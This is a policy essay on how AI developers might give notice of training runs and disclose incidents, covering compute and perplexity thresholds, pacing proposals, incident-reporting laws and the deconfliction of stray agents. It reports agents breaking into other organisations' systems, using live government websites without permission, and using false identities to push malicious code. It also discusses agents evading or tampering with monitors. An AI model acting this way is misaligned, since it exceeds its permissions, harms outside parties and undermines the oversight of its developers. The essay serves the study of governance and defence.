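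A notice can be useful even if it contains very little. A developer could tell rivals that it expects to begin a run above 10²⁶ operations within a given quarter, and name someone to call if its agents cause trouble. This would help with deconfliction without disclosing the model's design, although the timing alone might encourage a competitor to hurry.

### Changes of plan, and checking

Quarterly reports automatically capture some of the changes a developer makes after a run begins. The Commerce Department would also have required a company that had reported a run to keep reporting for the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing new. A company hiding a run during that time would have had to sign a false statement. The AI Act requires developers to keep their technical documentation up to date and provide it on request, so the Commission has to know what to ask for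 and when.

It is easier to verify a notice than to detect a training run that was never reported. A cluster of 100,000 chips draws more than 100 megawatts, so the electricity supplier and the data centre's owner know that a large operation is under way, but they can't readily tell whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. If a notice listed cloud providers and sites, as in Kolt and colleagues' scheme, a government could compare the developer's account with the provider's records. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

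A voluntary scheme has no fines, so Kolt and colleagues suggest a bond. Each developer would pay money in before joining and get it back in stages as long as it took part in good faith. In the repeated game described earlier, a developer that values the next period at 0.75 of the present one will cheat if its rival takes three periods to notice. The threat of losing a bond worth about one period's income would be enough to deter it. If the rival takes twelve periods to notice, deterring a developer that values the next period at 0.9 of the present one requires a bond worth about ten periods' income. No company is likely to put up that much, so a bond can supplement quick detection but not replace it.

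### What a count of operations misses

An outsider can roughly check a count of operations against the number of chips and how long they ran. Critics of the compute trigger argue that the count is becoming less closely related to what a model can do.

**Reinforcement learning.** Suppose a developer spends 8.8 × 10²⁵ operations on pre-training, then adds three stages of reinforcement learning at 5 × 10²⁴ each. No single stage reaches 10²⁶, but the total passes it during the third round of reinforcement learning. A rule with a 10²⁶ threshold would therefore cover this model only if it added the stages together. The AI Act and California's 2025 frontier AI law both use the cumulative total, and California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards its own threshold of 10²⁶.

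A threshold that adds up all of a model's training stages does not solve the problem of small runs that matter. Once a model passes the threshold, its developer could have to give notice of every minor adjustment, or might not have to give notice of a later stage that teaches the model to break into computers. A workable norm would need a further trigger for reinforcement learning, such as a stage that gives agents access to the internet or trains them on offensive cyber tasks. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 supports adding such a trigger. It paused reinforcement learning after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the law firm Holland & Knight.

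In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's skill. Training a small model with 30 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²³ operations, about a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. The AI Act's preamble also counts the operations used to generate synthetic training data, which closes part of the gap. Defenders of thresholds can reply that training the large model would have required a notice. That notice helps if the same developer trained both models or both developers report to the same authority, but not if a company copies a foreign rival's model through its public service. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for measures against such unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

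*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate it falls tenfold in roughly 27 months, so a capability that needed 10²⁶ operations when Biden signed his order would have needed 10²⁵ by early 2026. The plausible range for the halving time is five to fourteen months, but even at fourteen months, a fixed threshold would become obsolete within a few years.

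The usual reply is to revise the computing-power threshold. The American order allowed the Commerce Department to do so, and the AI Act allows the Commission to do the same. The Decoder reported that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed legislation that would require a review of the criteria at least once a year and eventually base them on capability instead of computing power, because the computing power needed for dangerous models will probably fall.

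*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends the measure on narrower grounds, as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, not as a basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs. This defence is especially convincing for notification. A notice places little burden on a developer, so a threshold that catches some harmless runs does little damage. Missing a dangerous run is the more serious error, and a threshold becomes more likely to miss one each year unless somebody lowers it.

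### Perplexity as an alternative

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Developers would not cross these limits until their ability to monitor and understand AI behaviour reached a defined milestone. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea.

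If a model gives probability p to each token that actually comes next, its average loss L is the mean of −ln p, and

perplexity = exp(L)

A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code. With natural logarithms, these are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity near 2, but does not know what they would be. He did not propose that range as the limit.

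Perplexity has one clear advantage over counting operations, which is that it falls when a better method produces a stronger model from the same computing power. As a trigger for notice, it has the drawback that a developer can forecast it before a run but can measure it only once training is under way. Exame points out that laboratories' figures are not comparable because each uses different data, and that later improvements can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured during pre-training. Perplexity therefore misses gains from reinforcement learning too.

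A common test set would address the first problem, but the companies would have to keep it out of their training data, since a model trained on the text predicts it unusually well. Pachocki recommends combining perplexity with other measurements and agreeing on shared standards for evaluation and transparency. According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), he wants an industry standard to specify a first limit and the milestones for exceeding it, but he named neither the limit nor a date.

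### The proposals to pace development

Pachocki's essay belongs to a wider debate over "pacing", which means deliberately slowing progress so that safety work can keep up. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). It later reached 1,224 signatures. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

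The signatories' central complaint was that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to slow down together. They did not ask for a pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, described their request as a call to prepare for future coordination without changing the current pace, and Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The request does not specify any tools, but training-run notices would be an obvious part of any means of slowing down together, since nobody can coordinate the timing of runs they do not know about.

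Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made a more definite proposal on 12 September. He set out three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
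3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators would examine training processes as well as finished models, and Amodei considers them the key to verifying any commitment to pacing. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). An evaluator inside the company could confirm to outsiders that a training run had started or stopped without revealing how the model worked.

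The second step comes closest to an agreement about runs. Holland & Knight describe how developers might limit the computing power used for training, the structure of runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. They also outline a checkpoint system. If a model can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate, for example, it must meet agreed safety conditions before its developer continues. Any of these limits would require developers to notify one another about their runs, because a company can hardly keep to a shared cap if it does not know what the others are training. Whether competitors may lawfully agree on such limits is a separate question.

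Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, and said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before acting on safety. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that he had already raised, at a staff meeting, the possibility of coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. In October he presented employees with three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it is to pace the technology, and that getting every frontier developer to agree on a method would be even harder.

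The first step has progressed furthest. Six METR researchers have had employee-like access at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. But in December, thezvi judged in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were not giving evaluators the full access they had promised, in order to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators who cannot see the details of a training run may be unable to confirm that a notice about it is accurate.

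On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, they include compulsory risk assessments before a developer trains an advanced model or uses it internally. An assessment due before training would also give advance notice to whoever received it. Among the plan's critics, Representative Greg Casar wants a ban on AI too powerful for people to control, while Thezvi supports the assessments but doubts that anyone can specify them tightly enough to stop an unwilling company from following the letter of the rule and ignoring its purpose.

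### Announcements of paused and delayed runs

Developers' public statements about their own runs are the closest thing to voluntary notices so far. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for the deployment of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. The public also learned the cause of the pause.

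Anthropic went further on 30 November by announcing a change to a run that had not begun. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said the company had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that the start moved from November to January. Six weeks of training on the cluster in the worked example takes about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the threshold in the American order.

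Amodei also announced that after training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. The company calls this waiting period experimental, and it is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for legislation. Still, it publicly commits Anthropic to an order of events that evaluators inside the company could check.

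These statements leave out a lot that a notice should include. Anthropic gave a reason and an approximate start, but the reports of its announcement mention neither the size of the run nor the hardware. OpenAI announced its August pause after it had begun. Each company also chose when to make its announcement, and both were announcing cautious decisions. A developer has much less reason to announce that it is starting a larger run than planned, or resuming one sooner than its safety staff would like, but rivals and governments would most want to know about these events.

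Anthropic's announcement shows that disclosing a delay need not be ruinous. The company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's price is weak evidence, particularly because the essay announcing the delay also contained a plan for legislation. Competitive harm may also appear later. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and his rivals now know they have that time.

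A search of news coverage to early December 2026 found no working agreement among frontier developers to notify one another of training runs. Companies may have private arrangements that the coverage missed. Pachocki's November essay announced no agreement between companies, as Exame noted, and Amodei's second step remained a proposal. A developer that crosses the European threshold must tell the Commission, but its competitors still have to rely on what it chooses to publish.

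## Written rules and proposals for disclosing incidents

Frontier developers have no working agreement to announce training runs to one another, but six have signed an agreement to exchange warnings about flaws and threats. Governments have also written more about incidents than about training runs. The EU, California and New York each set deadlines for reporting certain incidents, and in October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary guidance on handling them.

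These texts deal with different activities, and the Frontier Model Forum wants lawmakers to keep information sharing, incident reporting and incident response separate. For example, a developer might warn its competitors that an agent evaded a monitor. If a regulator can treat that warning as proof that the developer knew of a reportable incident, the developer's lawyers will want to review every such warning first, and some will never be sent. The Forum therefore argues that taking part in a sharing scheme should not create a duty to report. The drawback is that governments may also need warnings that are serious enough to send to competitors.

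### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum announced the agreement on 28 March 2025, after its members' experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling the scope and legal protections. The Forum had already tried a lighter approach, alerting researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) or OpenAI published a report on threats, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

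The agreement covers information about large risks to national security and public safety, mainly from advanced cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Members may share three kinds:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and how they work;
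- capabilities of concern, such as skill at cyberattacks or at acting without human direction.

A company that receives a warning may use it for nine purposes. Five are defensive: detecting threats, strengthening safeguards, monitoring for misuse, finding weaknesses in its own systems and planning for incidents. The other four are evaluating models, doing safety research, writing internal policy, and making models safer during development, for instance by generating training examples that address a known gap.

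These limits are easier to apply to a document than to what people learn from it. If a member warns that its newest model can carry out a cyberattack unaided, its rivals' managers also learn how far ahead that member is. A list of stolen passwords or jailbreaks reveals much less about the sender's progress.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* described the first year's results. Members had shared all three kinds of information, including security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the channel to write guidance and build test sets for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In May, the Forum added that sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements across member companies.

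Neither account gives the number of warnings, how soon companies sent them, or an example of a flaw that one member fixed because another reported it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of developers, found the details of implementation and use unclear, and the later posts add few details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether members use the channel often or hardly at all. The Forum could publish yearly totals for each category and the typical delay between discovery and warning without revealing anything useful to attackers.

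Most of the examples the Forum does give concern attackers, the subject on which one would expect companies to share information most readily. A foreign company that opened thousands of false accounts to copy a member's model would probably count as a threat under the agreement. Members would have a commercial reason to warn one another, since the same accounts might be used to copy all of their models. The Forum's two descriptions of the first year mention no such case.

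Warning rivals about one's own failure is harder. None of the three categories is specifically for incidents in which a member's agent damages someone else's systems. A member could report such an incident as a dangerous capability or a flaw in its test environment, but it would be admitting fault to competitors and creating a record that a court might later see. The Forum plans to test sharing with frontier developers outside its membership and is considering how to include governments, but including more parties would not make these admissions any easier.

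### The October 2026 practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published by NIST, NSA and CISA on 16 October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for dealing with a developer's own failures. They are for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Only the last three concern disclosure, but the other seven largely determine whether a developer has accurate information to disclose.

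Practices 1 and 2 cover preparation. The developer gives each agent only the access its task requires, states the task's limits in the agent's instructions, rehearses its response to incidents and brings in outside auditors. It should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in its security. Practices 3 and 4 cover monitoring, which includes planting decoys that raise an alarm when an agent goes out of bounds and making sure that agents cannot tamper with the monitors.

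Under practices 5 and 6, the developer shuts down the agent, pauses similar ones, and keeps logs detailed enough to reconstruct what happened. According to National Law Review, people check the key facts, and so do models from outside the model family under investigation. Practice 7 covers restarting, and one suggested test is to replay the incident and see whether the strengthened controls would have caught it. If the incident happened during training, the developer must also take care that its repairs don't reinforce the behaviour or teach the model to hide it.

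Each reporting practice covers a different recipient. Under Practice 8, developers should notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised or exploited, even if the agent used those systems only to reach others. If an agent reached a bank through a small company's badly configured server, the developer would notify both the bank and the company. Developers should then give timelines and transcripts to the people repairing the damage, and share lessons with evaluators and infrastructure suppliers.

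Practice 9 covers reporting to government. A developer first meets any legal duty to report, for example to CISA or the police, and can then volunteer details of control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, since an ordinary break-in report may describe only the damaged system. Practice 10 asks for public disclosure where appropriate. National Law Review's summary mentions no fixed deadline for any of the three.

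The definition of a control incident is broad in some respects. It covers an agent's uninstructed actions that breach a written or implicit policy, even if they affect no one outside the company and the agent does not break into anything. The agencies' examples include moving machinery without permission, making unauthorised payments and contacting outsiders. In a cybersecurity incident, the target is a computer system or its information, but one event can be both a cybersecurity incident and a control incident.

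The agencies exclude actions that an attacker instructed, as well as those of a deliberately corrupted model. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, supports the exclusion, arguing that an attack and an agent's own departure from its limits are very different events, though they may produce similar headlines. They also need different fixes, because a developer can filter out hostile commands without changing an agent's tendency to ignore limits.

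The exclusion works less well in the first hours of an incident. A developer may see that its agent has copied files from someone else's server long before it knows whether a hidden command caused the copying. The server's owner needs the same warning either way, so a sensible developer would notify the owner first and classify the event afterwards.

The word "significant" in the definition is a more lasting problem, because the agencies left a common severity scale for future work and asked each organisation to set its own criteria. A developer with strict criteria will report more incidents than a developer with lenient criteria and the same record. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans further guidance, including a revision of its main incident-response manual and a study of what reports about AI should contain.

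Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims exposed. Parnes co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. Practice 8 does ask developers to warn those affected, but the guidance is written for organisations that run agents. A town council whose website receives strange traffic would learn little from it about how to recognise an AI agent or find out who operates it.

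### The White House task force's demand

A week before the guidance appeared, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had set up to coordinate AI policy, demanded more than the agencies would ask for. Anthropic had reported that its test models had used government systems without permission. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quotes the task force's leaders as saying that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm, and that the process was "not optional".

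Officials described this as a mandate, but it has little legal force. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority, and Curi and colleagues noted that the statement specified no penalties. A developer that ignored it would still take a risk, because one of the task force's leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can pursue companies that mislead consumers about the safety of their products.

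The statement does not define an incident either. Read literally, it would require a developer to immediately report every successful jailbreak by any user, which is more than any company could report or any agency could process. It therefore needed a working procedure. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to build a system through which developers would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to make its recommendations.

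Two days later, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the task force, called incident reporting a central priority. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that mandatory reporting was under consideration. On 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for developers' safety reports, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Companies then agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to convene an independent oversight committee by 31 January 2027, as iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reported in early December. A search of news coverage up to early December found no finished reporting procedure, so developers had been ordered to disclose incidents immediately but had no agreed form, threshold or recipient for their reports.

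### Legal thresholds and deadlines

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that no federal law generally requires American developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Some general laws may apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and every state requires companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Vanguard USA reports that a Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours.

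The EU's code of practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set deadlines for AI developers to report incidents. Developers that sign the EU code can use it to show that they are meeting the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since August 2025 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
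| Recipient | The EU's AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new state office |
| What a developer must report | Death; serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury caused by tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or by loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | A list close to California's |
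| Deadline for the first report | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Start of the clock | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred |

California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Deception is the only item on the law's list of incidents that requires no actual harm, and the law excludes deception that an evaluation was designed to bring out.

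*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that California officials found the Hugging Face breach to be below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Hundreds of agents had attacked another company, but nobody was injured, and a billion dollars is a very high threshold for damage to computer systems. OpenAI did notify the European authorities. The EU code suits such an event much better because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately and does not require injury.

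New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours does not solve this problem, because it applies only to incidents on the list. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) raises further objections to the New York law. The law selects models partly by the computing power used to train them, which reveals little about what an agent can do with the tools it is given. It also relies on the developer to report incidents, but when a company releases a model's weights publicly, other people run the model on their own machines, and the developer may never see what goes wrong. Matias and Zhang propose that companies along the whole supply chain report incidents, and that reporting be made less burdensome, since the law gives some of them reasons to avoid it.

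All the deadlines in the table run from when the developer learns something, which may be long after the event, and none requires the developer to look for incidents by a certain date. Suppose an agent causes a reportable incident on 1 March and the developer finds it in its logs on 10 May. The report is due on 13 May in New York, 73 days after the event, and on 25 May in California, after 85 days. The two laws differ by 12 days, but searching the logs every week would have brought the report forward by more than two months under either one.

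### One event under each definition

Whether a disclosure rule covers an incident can depend on how the rule is worded. Suppose a developer is testing an agent on a private copy of a town's website for street-party permits. The copy crashes, and the agent finds the town's real website, which anyone may use, and submits 12 applications under made-up names. A clerk deletes them the next morning. No data leaks and no resident loses a permit. The developer had told the agent to practise on the copy, and nobody had told it to use any other site.

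| Text | Does the event count? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| October practices: control incident | Probably | The agent left the intended task without instruction, though the developer must judge whether this was "significant" |
| October practices: near miss | Only if it falls short of a control incident | The risk of a control incident must have been imminent or reasonably foreseeable |
| NIST's definition of a cybersecurity incident | Possibly | The agent broke into nothing, but false applications may violate the law or the site's rules of use |
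| EU code of practice | No | No serious harm and no serious cybersecurity breach |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | No injury, no catastrophic harm and no deception of the developer |
| Task force's statement | Yes, read literally | It covers all "incidents involving their models" |
| Frontier Model Forum's agreement | Unclear | Members may share concerns about autonomy, but only where it could cause large-scale harm |

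Small changes to the story would change these answers. If a hidden message on a web page had told the agent to use the real site, the event would no longer be a control incident, although the clerk would find the same 12 applications. If a network filter had stopped the agent just before it submitted the first form, the event would probably be a near miss, and the town would have no way of knowing about it. If the website had booked hospital appointments, and a patient had been seriously harmed because false bookings filled the calendar, the developer would have 15 days to report it under the EU code. California's law would also apply if the state accepted that the agent was out of control and had caused the injury.

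The academic paper *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a working definition of an incident as an event that caused or could have caused real-world harm. Whether the permit applications qualify depends on how broadly one reads "could have", because they might have crowded out a real application, but the harm would have been trivial. The American agencies ask instead whether the agent departed from its limits, which a developer can often establish from its own logs without tracing the effects on other people. That makes their test more useful for early warning, but it also covers inconsequential departures.

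Something very similar happened in 2026, when an Anthropic test model filed incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. Hoefer thinks this looks much like the control incident the agencies describe. The department processed none of the applications, and neither California's list nor the EU code's would cover the filings under the definitions above. But the filings helped prompt the task force's demand, the strongest statement on disclosure by American officials that year. The legal thresholds are based on harm, while the officials were reacting to an agent acting without authority on a government system, and to learning about it weeks or months later. A developer that relied only on the statutes to decide what to report would have misjudged what the government wanted to know.

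### How much to report, and how soon

GovAI's brief, published on 18 September, starts from the observation that the public learned of the year's incidents from researchers, victims, government evaluators and the companies themselves. Several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, but those rules had not reliably brought the incidents to light. The brief makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

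1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it possible to trace agents more reliably to whoever is responsible for them.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports.
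7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry.

The Frontier Model Forum published its warnings in May, before the summer's incidents. It opposes the first recommendation most directly, because it wants companies to report near misses only through voluntary channels, so that these reports do not bury the important ones. It also warns that vague triggers would lead each company to report different things.

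The volume could be large. OpenAI's review of its past evaluation and training runs covered billions of them. If one run in a million came close to breaching a control, a billion runs would produce 1,000 near misses, too many for a small government office to investigate individually. But many would probably have the same cause, such as one faulty network filter. A rule could require a single report per cause, with a count of the runs affected, and immediate notice only when the agent could have reached an outside system. That would meet much of the Forum's objection, and the authority would still learn of the fault.

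Voluntary channels may also not be enough. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Google admitted to break-ins by their own AI soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. All four companies had belonged to the Forum's sharing agreement since March 2025. Because the channel is confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether none of them had noticed the problem before July, one had noticed and kept quiet, or a warning went out and did not help. The episode is weak evidence against the agreement, but the Forum has published no evidence for it on this point.

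The Forum warns that a short deadline will produce unreliable reports if lawmakers also expect a full analysis of the cause. The EU code avoids much of this problem by splitting the report. A first notice gives the basic facts within days, updates follow at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with the root cause is due within 60 days of resolution. Developers could adopt the same sequence voluntarily. The early notice may turn out to be wrong, but for the town in the example, a false alarm would take up an afternoon of a clerk's time, while a late warning about a real break-in could leave other intruders free to use the same hole for months.

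Despite their differences, both organisations believe that companies will say less if every report exposes them to punishment. The Forum also warns that a mandate to report does not create the capacity to respond, which is consistent with GovAI's call for proper investigations and follow-up. The October practices already include preserving evidence and writing reports on what went wrong, but developers are not obliged to follow them. The practices also cover training and evaluation, where many of the year's incidents occurred.

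GovAI's proposal to make agents traceable has received less attention than near misses, but it would let those affected by an incident, and not only the developer, start the disclosure process. The town in the example sees only a dozen odd applications from an unfamiliar address. If it can't connect them to a developer, it has nobody to ask, and disclosure depends on whether the developer finds the event and decides to report it.

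### Singapore's pilot and OpenAI's answer

Singapore has proposed collecting information from those affected by incidents as well. At an online meeting of leaders from 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong suggested a small international pilot for incident reporting. Participants would first agree on common categories of incident and what information to share, then work out how to collect and exchange it securely. They would consider a wider framework only after testing this.

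Wong pointed out that most information about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, although governments and businesses that use the models also encounter serious failures. He wanted participants in the pilot to learn from near misses too, including those below existing reporting thresholds. A common set of categories would help reduce the differences in the permit example, where the same 12 forms count as an incident under one text but not under another. His proposal, as The Straits Times reported it, did not specify who would take part, when the pilot would begin or how quickly participants would have to report.

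OpenAI had answered an earlier, simpler request from Singapore. On 13 October, the country's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said that Singapore and other governments had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Two days later, OpenAI's Chris Lehane promised that the company would contact affected agencies and organisations in Singapore as soon as it had identified an incident and was confident of the finding. The Straits Times reported that he did not commit to a deadline and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether the government would set one.

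Lehane supported common international standards, with each government free to choose its own time limit. He also said that OpenAI lets affected organisations decide whether to be named publicly. The time limit in his promise starts only when OpenAI considers itself confident. The company identified the Medicare break-in in August and told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a public mailbox.

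## Contact points, exercises and deconfliction

OpenAI knew whom to tell once it had found the Medicare break-in. But an organisation that notices a stray agent before its developer does may not know whose it is, or whether it is part of a test, an attack or a customer's badly supervised project.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave advanced agents a cybersecurity challenge and internet access. According to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Investigators found unauthorised real-world activity in 10 of the 122 runs, but no resulting harm.

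A maintainer in this position can end a test most quickly by calling whoever can switch the agent off. After an attack, the maintainer should change passwords, check earlier contributions and warn other projects. Assuming that the activity is an attack is safer but takes days of work, and if the traffic comes from abroad, a government may assume the same.

### The steps of deconfliction

Before a test, everyone involved has to agree on which systems the agents may touch, as ordinary security testers do with their clients. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes simulated attacks by CISA on two organisations that had asked for them. The testers took over several workstations at one organisation without the security staff noticing, while staff at the other caught the first attempt. In both cases, somebody inside the organisation knew about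 the test and could explain it if the staff raised the alarm.

An AI developer can't get consent from everyone on the internet, so it has to block its agents from everything except a list of systems whose owners have agreed. Its partners must work from the same list. Parnes reports that a misunderstanding with an outside evaluator left Anthropic's test machines on the live internet, while the models had been told they were in an offline simulation.

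During the test, the agents' traffic should be identifiable. A developer could label each web request or publish the network addresses it uses, but an attacker can copy a label. A digital signature is much harder to fake. The developer publishes a public key and uses the matching private key to sign each request as it leaves the test environment. Anyone who receives the request can check the signature against the public key. The agent need not see the signature, so signing does not have to alert it that it is in a test.

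Signing works only while the agent's traffic passes through the developer's gateway. An agent that escapes through a software flaw, or operates from somebody else's computer, sends unsigned requests. A valid signature shows who is responsible, but unsigned requests may still come from a test. Recipients should also treat a break-in as unauthorized even if the requests are signed.

Each side needs a contact who can act at any hour. This should be a staffed role, not one person, because people take holidays and change jobs. Many websites already list a security contact in a security.txt file, and large developers have addresses for researchers who find flaws in their products. Those addresses help only if whoever reads messages sent there can find out whether an agent belongs to the company. An organisation without security staff could go through its national computer emergency response team,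 which already passes on warnings about ordinary cyberattacks.

Connecting an agent to whoever runs it, known as attribution, is probably the hardest step. The recipient could send the developer the time of the activity, the addresses involved and a sample request. The developer would search its logs and say whether the agent was its own, without having to explain what it was testing.

A "yes" is more informative than a "no". Suppose the recipient thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent belongs to a certain developer, and that the developer's search would find 60% of its own stray agents and never claim someone else's. After a "no", the chance that the agent is the developer's is still

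(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

If the search would find 95% of them, the figure falls to about 5%. OpenAI did not find the Medicare break-in until August, so it might have honestly denied responsibility in June. Until a developer has finished searching, "We have not found it yet" would be a better answer than "no". The recipient may have to ask several developers, so a shared desk that forwards one query to all of them would save time.

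Once a developer confirms that an agent is its own, it must be able to stop the agent. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes that isolating one computer may not be enough, because an agent can have access to many connected services. Parnes recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credential, which the operator can revoke. Developers also need to verify requests to stop, because otherwise someone could halt a rival's training run with a false email. A developer could immediately pause the one agent that matches the requester's evidence, and wait for confirmation before stopping anything larger.

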